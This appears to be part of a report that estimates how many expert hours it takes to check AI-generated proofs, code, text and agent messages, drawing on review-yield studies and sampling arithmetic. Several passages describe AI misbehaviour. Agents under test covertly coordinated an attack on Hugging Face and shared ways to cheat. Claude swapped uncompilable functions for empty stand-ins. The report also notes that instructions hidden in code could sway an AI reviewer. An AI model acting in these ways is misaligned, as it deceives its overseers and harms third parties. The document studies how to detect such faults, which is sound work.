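A rate per page is a poor guide to how long a proof takes to formalise. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example on Lean Zulip (2025). The mathematician Peter Scholze had challenged Lean's users to formalise one of his own theorems. Fewer than ten lines of the paper reduced the theorem to a more elementary statement, whose proof took about eight pages. The community formalised the eight pages in six months, but the ten lines took over a year, partly because they used concepts that Lean's library did not yet contain.

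Volunteers did much of this work, so the length of a project is weak evidence of how many hours people spent on it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who led a project to formalise the prime number theorem, describes software engineers who worked on it for a few hours at weekends. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) also notes that several well-known formalisations needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

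The de Bruijn factor, explained on the same blog, is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A high factor means that formalising a proof by hand takes a lot of work. It matters much less when a machine writes the formal version, since nobody has to read the proof. The auditor's work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, so S in the formula for hours covers only those few lines instead of the whole proof.

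The audit saves an enormous amount of time on a very long proof, because doubling the proof's length would not make the audit longer. Alpöge told the Associated Press that his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. At the four pages an hour that mathematical referees seem to average, reading them once would take 62,500 hours, or 35 years of full-time work.

For an ordinary paper, the audit may save no time. Suppose its theorem needs 300 lines of new definitions, and two people each read them at 50 lines an hour. That would take 12 hours of their combined time, more than a referee usually spends on the whole paper. Ten lines would take them less than half an hour combined. The rate of 50 lines an hour is a guess. Nobody has measured how fast people can audit definitions or how many wrong ones they miss. Researchers could find out fairly easily by planting errors like the one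 in the twin prime example and timing the auditors.

### Can formal checking replace referees?

The best argument for replacing referees with proof assistants is that referees check little of a proof, and even less when they trust the author. A proof assistant checks every step in the same way, whoever wrote it. Kontorovich told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier" than he is.

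This matters more for machine-written proofs because they are numerous and their error rate is unknown, and light refereeing works only if most submissions are sound. In a formal proof, the chance of an invalid step is tiny even if the system that wrote it is unreliable. The remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement may not match the intended theorem.

Formal checking can also free experts for more interesting work. A participant in Buzzard's discussion was reassured that a program had fully verified one result, because readers could now concentrate on its geometric ideas.

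Buzzard objects to trusting AI systems to write definitions, and the examples of wrong statements support his objection. In some areas of mathematics, even specialists find it hard to state a theorem formally, and a mistake in the statement makes checking the proof worthless. This is a good reason to keep human auditors, but because they would not need to read the proof, it is a weak reason to keep referees in their present role.

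Mathematicians' most common objection is that a proof should explain why something is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that proofs should impart understanding as well as certainty. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has so far given mathematicians only certainty. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper, and Gómez-Serrano said that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

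A referee would probably have sent that paper back for rewriting. Referees also judge whether a result is new and important, which a kernel can't check. A Lean proof is therefore the strongest argument for Rowland's view that referees should spend their few hours on clarity instead of trying to certify every step. Journals could require a formal proof where practical and ask the referee to check the statement and assess the exposition. This would change referees' work but might not save them time.

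Explaining a proof can take far longer than checking it. Perelman's short papers took other mathematicians years to work out in full, and the Riemann proof is thousands of times as long. Wiles could answer his referees' questions, but Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians who get stuck on it may therefore have questions that no person can answer.

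## Do rates measured on human work hold for machine-generated work?

Most of the rates in the earlier sections come from people checking other people's work. Those rates could be wrong for machine-generated work in two ways. Reviewers might need more or less time to check the same amount of material properly. Or they might work at their usual speed but find a different share of the defects, which a team would miss if it only timed its reviews.

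### Why checking might be slower or faster

People who don't understand a point usually explain it badly, so referees become suspicious when a proof suddenly gets vague. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so readers don't get that warning. Reviewers also know from experience where people tend to make mistakes, such as the hardest step of a proof. A model may get the hard step right and a routine one wrong, and a referee who skims the routine steps would miss the error.

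Machine-generated work also often lacks an author who can explain what it was meant to do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29% of them when AI had written the code, and for 15% when a person had.

People may also trust machines too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while.

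Those are reasons to think the old rates are too fast, but the rates could also be too slow. Compilers, tests and formal checks can remove some defects before anyone starts reading. Machine-written code can follow a uniform style, which might prevent many of the style and readability issues that Lucent's inspection teams spent time recording. Developers can also tell a model to keep each change small, explain it and supply tests. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier qualitative research had hinted that changes are easier to review when the author divides them logically.

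Removing the easy defects beforehand leaves the reader less to correct, but the reader also finds a smaller share of the defects that remain, as with the spell-checked manuscript.

### Programmers who checked an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people, most of whom described their Python skills as intermediate. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participants decided when it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a hidden fault but passed the tests. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

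Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the code is sound.

They rarely failed through doing nothing. In all but six of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the supplied tests. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would leave a balance that should have been zero and wasn't. The published counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

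| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes fixing the fault after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough on the other tasks.

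Skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. The advanced programmers' 57% is close to the yields of 52% to 61% in Paulk's data for reviews that kept to the recommended speed, but this may be a coincidence. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so a different choice of faults would have given a different average. The experiment had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show whether an agent's faults are harder to find than a colleague's.

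Participants showed some sign of automation complacency. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had their tasks in that second order, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

It is unclear whether reviewers grow complacent in ordinary work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests that agents had submitted to public projects. The share merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written pull requests. They contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also found that agents' changes get more independent review than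 people's if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, which is debatable, and less if not.

### Do people judge code differently when they know AI wrote it?

Strong automation bias might make reviewers less critical of code labelled as AI-assisted. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two or four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether it gave the author a junior or senior title.

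The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. But they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it. Nearly all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code, so the finding about the AI label may not apply where AI is less familiar.

Ratings and comment counts don't measure yield. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

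In a second experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied decisions instead of ratings. They asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as proposed by a person or by an AI system made no statistically supported difference.

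Practitioners describe their own behaviour rather differently. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes, and 44% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. They may be describing their standards rather than their habits, or thinking of changes that an agent wrote alone, whereas Butler and colleagues' label described a human author who had used AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite a small laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which programmers did more of some kinds of checking and performed better when told that a language model had written the code.

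None of this evidence supports changing a review rate just because a machine wrote the code. There is a better case for reviewing complex code more slowly, whoever wrote it.

### Rare faults and wandering attention

As AI systems improve, their faults should become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this effect too.

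Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people don't become much worse at telling a target from a harmless object. They mainly start to demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these two things:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets that people report, F is the share of empty images in which they wrongly report one, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people can tell the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to report a target. Someone who reports 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of empty images has a d′ of 2.95 and a c of 0. If they become more cautious and c rises to 0.95, with d′ unchanged, they report only 70% of targets and raise false alarms on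 less than 1% of empty images.

A reviewer of very reliable code could miss a larger share of the faults and still let fewer through, because the code contains fewer. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when there were 50 per hundred images and 30% when there was only one, which works out to 3.5 and 0.3 missed targets per hundred images. But anyone who assumed the old yield would underestimate how many faults remained.

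The effect may be weaker in code review than in image search. A searcher makes a quick yes-or-no decision about a known type of target, while a reviewer works through an argument or a program and usually finds something to comment on. Code reviewers also seldom find out what they missed, and Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on medical images of cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right.

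Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only one remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. A software team could try a similar remedy by planting known faults among the changes its reviewers read, which would also let it measure the share of those faults they catch.

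Attention can also fade during a session. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Older research on vigilance also found that people often miss rare signals. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Code also stays in view, so a programmer whose mind has wandered can reread it.

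Dissanayake and colleagues saw no such decline across their six tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw which of their solutions were wrong. This probably made them test more carefully, though practice may also have helped. The tasks were too short to show what happens after hours of reading, so the results don't contradict the limits of one or two hours that Cisco and Fagan recommended.

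### What automated checks leave behind

People could safely read machine-written code much faster if automated tests caught nearly everything. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much such tests miss. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and it uses tests to score an AI system's solutions. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 solutions written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covered the solutions that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

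The maintainers would have merged only between a third and a half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests. METR also mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed.

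The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written solutions. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, the model's adjusted score is 50% using METR's figure, 62% using 55%, and 42% using 81%.

Some rejected solutions had no defect in the sense code inspectors use. Maintainers rejected some for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The AI systems had only one attempt and no feedback, which human contributors rarely face, and newer models may do better. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, which would help in estimating hours, but didn't report the times in its article.

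Formal checks can miss faults in ordinary software for the same reason they can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 12 small programs, each in a sound version and a version with a planted defect. All 24 versions passed formal verification, because the properties the verifier checked didn't rule out the defects. An AI auditor then caught 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. One of the researchers spent about five minutes on each pair, but already knew which version was defective, so this doesn't show how long a real audit would take.

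Automated checks reduce the number of defects without making the remaining ones easier to find. A team with good tests can expect fewer faults per thousand lines, but this alone doesn't justify reading faster if the team wants to catch the faults the tests missed.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most code changes should no longer require human review. He says that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, that authors often wait more than a day for a response, and that research at Microsoft found reviews poor at catching deep errors in logic. When an agent has written the code, he expects a reviewer to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He thinks compulsory human review would then cause delays and create a false sense of security. He wants an independent agent to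 review each change, and people to read only those that are high-risk, raise new architectural questions, need a legally accountable human or leave the agent uncertain.

Some of the evidence supports him. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden faults but felt sure of their work. At the company where human review coverage fell, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled changes were not followed by disproportionately more fixes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessing AI-written reviews of research papers also noted that the AI reviewer had opened the code behind a paper, which human reviewers would not have done.

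Human reading could stop being worthwhile if agents remove most defects first. Suppose 1,000 lines contain ten defects, and a person who reads them in five hours finds half, or one defect per hour. If an agent has already removed nine of the ten, a reader who still finds half of what remains needs ten hours per defect. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's projects needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect that reached formal testing, so human reading would roughly break even. If the agent removed 95% of the defects, each further one would take 20 hours to find, and leaving it for testing to catch would usually take less time. Human reading would be even less worthwhile if the defects that agents miss are also hard for people to find.

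But the calculation depends on the share of defects that agents catch in real code, and Monperrus gives no measurement of that share. He cites AI systems' high scores on SWE-bench, which METR's maintainers give good reason to discount. He also cites research that found AI reviewers' comments comparable to those of trained people, but if, as he says, people are bad at finding serious bugs, that doesn't show that AI reviewers are good at it.

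Detection rates vary widely in tests with planted faults. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers inserted into scientific papers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. That test used only five short functions.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which the developers planted 65 defects in their scientific software. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of them. The automatic checks alone let 47 through to the reviewer. The models tested as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of those 47, and the one that caught the most also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes.

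False alarms do little harm in that pipeline because another agent tries again. They would be a much bigger problem if people had to examine every change the AI reviewer rejected. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. At those rates, the reviewer would reject about 49 faulty changes and 551 sound ones. People would have to read all 600, and about one in twelve would be faulty.

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may silently approve a faulty change, and that agents may share blind spots with the models that wrote the code. He proposes using several independent agents, but extra agents, like extra human readers, add little if they all miss the same faults. In one case in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, the reviewer criticized the wrong thing in all five runs and declared the faulty function correct, so more runs would have added only false confidence.

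An attacker could also hide instructions in a change that persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

His proposal is reasonable for routine changes that are easy to undo, especially where human approval has already become a formality. For other code, a team should first find out what its agents miss. It could plant faults in real changes and ask experts to read a random sample of the changes the agents approved, without telling them which contain planted faults. The share of planted faults the experts found would show how far to trust their count of real faults.

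## How many expert hours would a given batch of machine output take?

A team can use the formula from the first section, H = f × p × S / r + o, to estimate how many expert hours it needs to check any batch of its agents' work. This section applies it to four batches: a large program that AI agents translated into another programming language, OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, 100,000 words of machine-written text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents sent each other. Only the machine-written text is hypothetical.

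The table assumes that one person examines the whole batch once, so f and p are both 1, and that there is no overhead. The rates come from the earlier sections, except the 80 hours per manuscript, which is an assumption.

| Batch | Task | Size | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated program | Finding defects | 535,496 lines | 1,070 hours (500 lines an hour) | 2,680 hours (200 lines an hour) |
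| Manuscripts | Refereeing | 722 manuscripts | 6,140 hours (8.5 hours each) | 57,800 hours (80 hours each) |
| Text | Copyediting | 100,000 words, or 400 manuscript pages | 50 hours (8 pages an hour) | 80 hours (5 pages an hour) |
| Messages and files | Sorting | 70,000 items | 700 hours (100 an hour) | 1,400 hours (50 an hour) |

### Half a million lines of code

Bun is a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the translation took 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not neutral.

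The size of this batch depends on which lines are counted. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, but reviewers would read the Rust version, which had about 780,000 lines in July. The change that Sumner merged added over a million lines, some of which may not have been program code.

| What one person reads | Lines | Hours at 500 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
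| As many lines as the Zig version had | 535,496 | 1,070 | 2,680 |
| The Rust version in July | 780,000 | 1,560 | 3,900 |
| Every line the merge added | 1,009,272 | 2,020 | 5,050 |

If we also assume that reviewers can read closely for three hours a day, 2,680 hours is about 890 reviewer-days. The 780,000 lines would take 1,300 reviewer-days, so a team of ten would need 26 weeks to read what the agents produced in 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. It would take 390 people, each reading 200 lines an hour, to keep up with that.

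Checking that a translation is faithful also means reading the original. Reading both versions at 200 lines an hour would take about 6,600 hours, although the second version of each passage should go faster because the reader already knows what it is supposed to do. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, or 5,400 hours at 1,800 hours each. A careful comparison could therefore take longer than translating by hand. A full inspection by a team of four at Fagan's rates would take about 46,000 hours.

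Nobody attempted anything like that. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished a first draft in about two days. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the new version without translation. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the code after every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

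He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the Zig original. At 500 lines an hour for 16 hours a day, he would have read 88,000 lines in the 11 days, or 11% of the Rust version. The real share before the merge must have been lower, because he spent much of that time supervising the agents.

By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig performed a step and then confirmed the result. The matching Rust command runs only in versions built for debugging, so the step disappeared from the released version. Reviewers who didn't know about this difference could easily have approved the translation, however slowly they compared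 the two lines. The faulty twin prime theorem posed the same difficulty for a number theorist who had never used Lean.

If a person had read the 780,000 lines at 200 an hour and found half of those 19 regressions, each one would have taken about 410 hours. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's figure for formal testing was 5 to 17 hours per defect, so on this evidence a full reading would have been a waste of time.

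But the 19 regressions are only those that people had noticed within two months. Sumner doesn't say how many problems the 11 later rounds of AI security review found. The new version was still a preview for most users, although Claude Code already used it and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. If the merged code had contained 1,000 defects, the same reader would have found 500 of them at about eight hours each, which is within the laboratory's range. So whether a full reading was worthwhile depends on how many defects nobody had found.

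Reading only the riskiest code would take much less time. About 27,000 lines of the Rust version are in unsafe blocks, where the compiler allows operations it cannot prove are safe. One person could read those lines in 135 hours at 200 lines an hour, although understanding them would also mean looking at some of the surrounding code. However, none of the four regressions that Sumner explains in detail seems to have come from an unsafe block, so reading only those blocks would probably have missed all four.

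### 722 mathematical manuscripts

The low estimate assumes 8.5 hours of checking for each of OpenAI's manuscripts, which is within the 8 to 10 hours that editors of mathematics journals remember as typical. For 722 manuscripts, that comes to about 6,140 hours. Including or excluding the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew makes almost no difference to the total.

The high estimate of 57,800 hours assumes 80 hours each, or two full working weeks. No survey supports 80 hours as an average. The figure is meant for a referee who tries to verify nearly every step, and it is within the range of the longest reviews that Greiffenhagen's interviewees remembered.

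The length of the manuscripts would help test both figures, but OpenAI's earlier releases offer only a rough guide. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in a 249-page document (Quartz, 2026), an average of about 25 pages each. If the later manuscripts are about that long, a referee who spends 8.5 hours on one checks about three pages an hour, close to the four that Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest. A referee who takes 80 hours would spend more than three hours on each page.

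Some of the manuscripts only give alternative proofs or consequences of their family's main result, as Free Press Journal explains. Someone checking only whether the main results are true could skip most of these, as well as the arguments that already have a Lean proof. The table assumes one main result per family.

| What referees check | Number | At 8.5 hours each | At 80 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
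| Every manuscript | 722 | 6,140 hours | 57,800 hours |
| One main result per family | 372 | 3,160 hours | 29,800 hours |
| Main results without a Lean proof | 216 | 1,840 hours | 17,300 hours |

The other 156 main results need an audit of their formal statements. If two auditors each checked every line at the guessed rate of 50 lines an hour, this would take about 60 hours in total if each statement needed only ten new lines of definitions, and about 1,900 hours if each needed 300. Adding these totals to the last row gives a range of roughly 1,900 to 19,200 hours.

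The model produced the results much faster than anyone could check them. Most took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service at the time. Nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI could therefore produce another batch of this size with little human work, but referees would need another 6,140 hours to check it, even at the faster rate.

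It would also be hard to find referees for this work. The low estimate is about three and a half years of full-time work for one person, but no single person could referee number theory, operator algebras and statistical physics. If each referee took one manuscript, OpenAI would need 722 referees. Publons found an average of 2.4 invitations per review across all fields. At that rate, editors would have to send about 1,700 invitations.

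### 100,000 words of text

A copyeditor who covers 5 to 8 manuscript pages an hour needs 50 to 80 hours to edit 100,000 words. Experienced freelancers typically bill 20 hours a week, so that is two and a half to four weeks of work. If the text is difficult, the handbook's rate drops to 2 to 4 pages an hour, and the same number of words would take 100 to 200 hours.

None of this would tell the client whether the text is true. Fact-checking the same text at 124 words an hour, *Discover* magazine's target for a feature, would take about 800 hours. A team that budgets 80 hours for review and expects a copyeditor to catch invented facts has allowed about a tenth of the time needed.

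Checking time also depends on how the text is divided, because each piece needs its own setup. At 1.7 hours of setup per piece and 133 words an hour, the rates that fit *Discover*'s targets, one 100,000-word report would take about 750 hours. The same number of words in 426 short items, each with its own subject and sources, would take nearly 1,500 hours, including over 700 for setup. Companies that use AI to write many short texts may therefore need more checking time per word than those that use it to write a few long ones.

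### 70,000 messages and files

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

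The raw data had about 1.2 million entries because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembling the pieces left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries that the investigators could not classify with confidence. A planner who used 1.2 million as S would estimate 12,000 to 24,000 hours for sorting, about 17 times too many.

The table's estimate of 700 to 1,400 hours assumes that reviewers work as fast as lawyers sorting documents, which may be too fast here. Most of the files were compressed, so a reviewer would have to unpack them before reading. Many messages were strings of capital letters and abbreviations that made little sense without their context. One agent asked another to find a way to "bind forge", and the investigators say they don't know what that meant. TREC's volunteers reviewed 21.5 badly scanned documents an hour, and at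 that speed the batch would take about 3,300 hours.

Reading the agents' records would take far longer. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading at a typical 238 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours, or 38 years of full-time work.

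Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. If all three worked 12 hours a day, that comes to 216 reviewer-hours, less than a third of the low estimate for sorting the messages alone. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and rated the examples they found from 1 to 5. Simple text-matching rules sorted the messages by type. The investigators read many messages themselves, along with transcript excerpts chosen mostly by the agents.

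The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had to check. At 250 words a page, reading a thousand pages once takes about 18 hours, but checking them at the rate *Discover* checks a feature would take about 2,000 hours. The investigators say they had no time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches. They also found that the agents had made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

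GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A plan for AI-assisted review therefore has to include expert hours for checking the AI reviewer. In this case, the investigators could do only limited spot checks.

### How much work does sampling save?

Reading a random sample reduces f, the fraction examined. Suppose a share b of the items are bad, and a reviewer who examines a bad item notices the fault with probability y. The chance of finding at least one fault in n randomly chosen items is

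1 − (1 − b × y)^n

If 5% of the items are faulty and reviewers never miss a fault, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If reviewers catch only 60% of the faulty items, each item in the sample has a 3% chance of being found faulty, and the sample has to grow to 99 to give the same 95% chance.

| Share of items that are bad | Sample needed if reviewers catch every fault | Sample needed if they catch 60% |
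|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The sample size hardly depends on the size of the batch, so sampling saves the most time on large batches of small items. Sorting 99 messages takes one or two hours, compared with 700 to 1,400 for the whole batch. Copyediting 99 pages takes 12 to 20 hours, compared with 50 to 80 for the whole batch. The Zig version of Bun had 1,448 files. If the Rust version has as many, 99 of them would contain about 53,000 lines, which would take about 270 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A sample of 99 manuscripts would still take between 840 and 7,900 hours.

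A random sample can expose a common problem very effectively. On their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check how complete the set was, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts.

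The investigators then repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified the agent behind six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written "well over 95%" of the messages. Even if all 99 identifications were right, one failure in 100 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%, so the sample supports "over 95%" but hardly supports "well over 95%".

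Sampling also suits machine-written work because a model may repeat the same mistake in many places. Sumner had Claude translate three files before the rest. A fault affecting half of the files would have had an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of those three. Later he noticed that when functions would not compile, Claude was replacing them with empty stand-ins, and that it was writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Bodkin and colleagues also propose auditing a sample of an AI developer's work, because it can detect systematic failures of understanding without much extra effort.

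A small sample will probably miss a rare fault. Suppose one of the 722 manuscripts has a fatal error that other mathematicians will build on. A sample of 99 has a 14% chance of including it, and if the referee catches such errors 60% of the time, the chance of finding it is about 8%. To have a 95% chance of including a single bad item, the team must examine 95% of the batch, whatever its size. Even if one referee reads every manuscript, the chance of finding the error is 60%.

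A random sample is also no more likely to include a serious fault than a minor one that is equally common. A sample of 99 messages would almost certainly show that agents were sharing ways to cheat, because thousands of the 70,000 messages were about that. If ten messages revealed a plan to deceive the people in charge, the sample would have about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents search every transcript for attempts to deceive people, but could not rule out more serious examples that occurred only a few times.

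A sample in which reviewers find no faults is therefore easy to overinterpret. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, finding none in 99 items is good evidence that less than 5% of the batch is bad, but a 4% fault rate in 70,000 messages would still mean 2,800 bad ones. The conclusion also depends on estimating the yield correctly. If the faults are subtle and reviewers catch only 30%, their chance of finding at least one fault in 99 items when 5% of the batch is bad falls from 95% to 78%.

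A team can combine the two approaches by sampling the whole batch for common faults and reading all of the parts where a rare fault would do the most damage. For Bun, reading a sample of 99 files and all the unsafe blocks would take about 400 hours, roughly a tenth of the time for a full reading. This works only if the team can predict where the dangerous faults are likely to be, and Bun's known regressions suggest that the team might guess wrong.

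### Which inputs change the estimate most?

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the number of hours. The examples come from the four batches, and the inputs could rank differently for other batches.

| Input | Example | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction examined (f) | All 70,000 messages or a sample of 99 | About 700 times |
| | All 722 manuscripts or a sample of 99 | 7 times |
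| Depth of checking, which determines r | Fact-checking or copyediting 100,000 words | 10–16 times |
| | 80 or 8.5 hours per manuscript | 9 times |
| What counts as one item (S) | 1.2 million entries or 70,000 messages and files | 17 times |
| | 722 manuscripts or 372 families | 2 times |
| Number of readers (p) | Four readers or one | 4 times |
| Speed at a given depth (r) | 200 or 500 lines of code an hour | 2.5 times |
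| | 5 or 8 pages of copyediting an hour | 1.6 times |
| Overhead (o) | Fact-checking 426 short items or one long report | 2 times |

The fraction of the batch examined has the largest effect on expert hours, but whoever plans the check chooses it rather than having to estimate it, and a smaller fraction gives less assurance. For the hypothetical text, the fraction matters less than the depth of checking, because the 99 pages examined are already a quarter of the batch.

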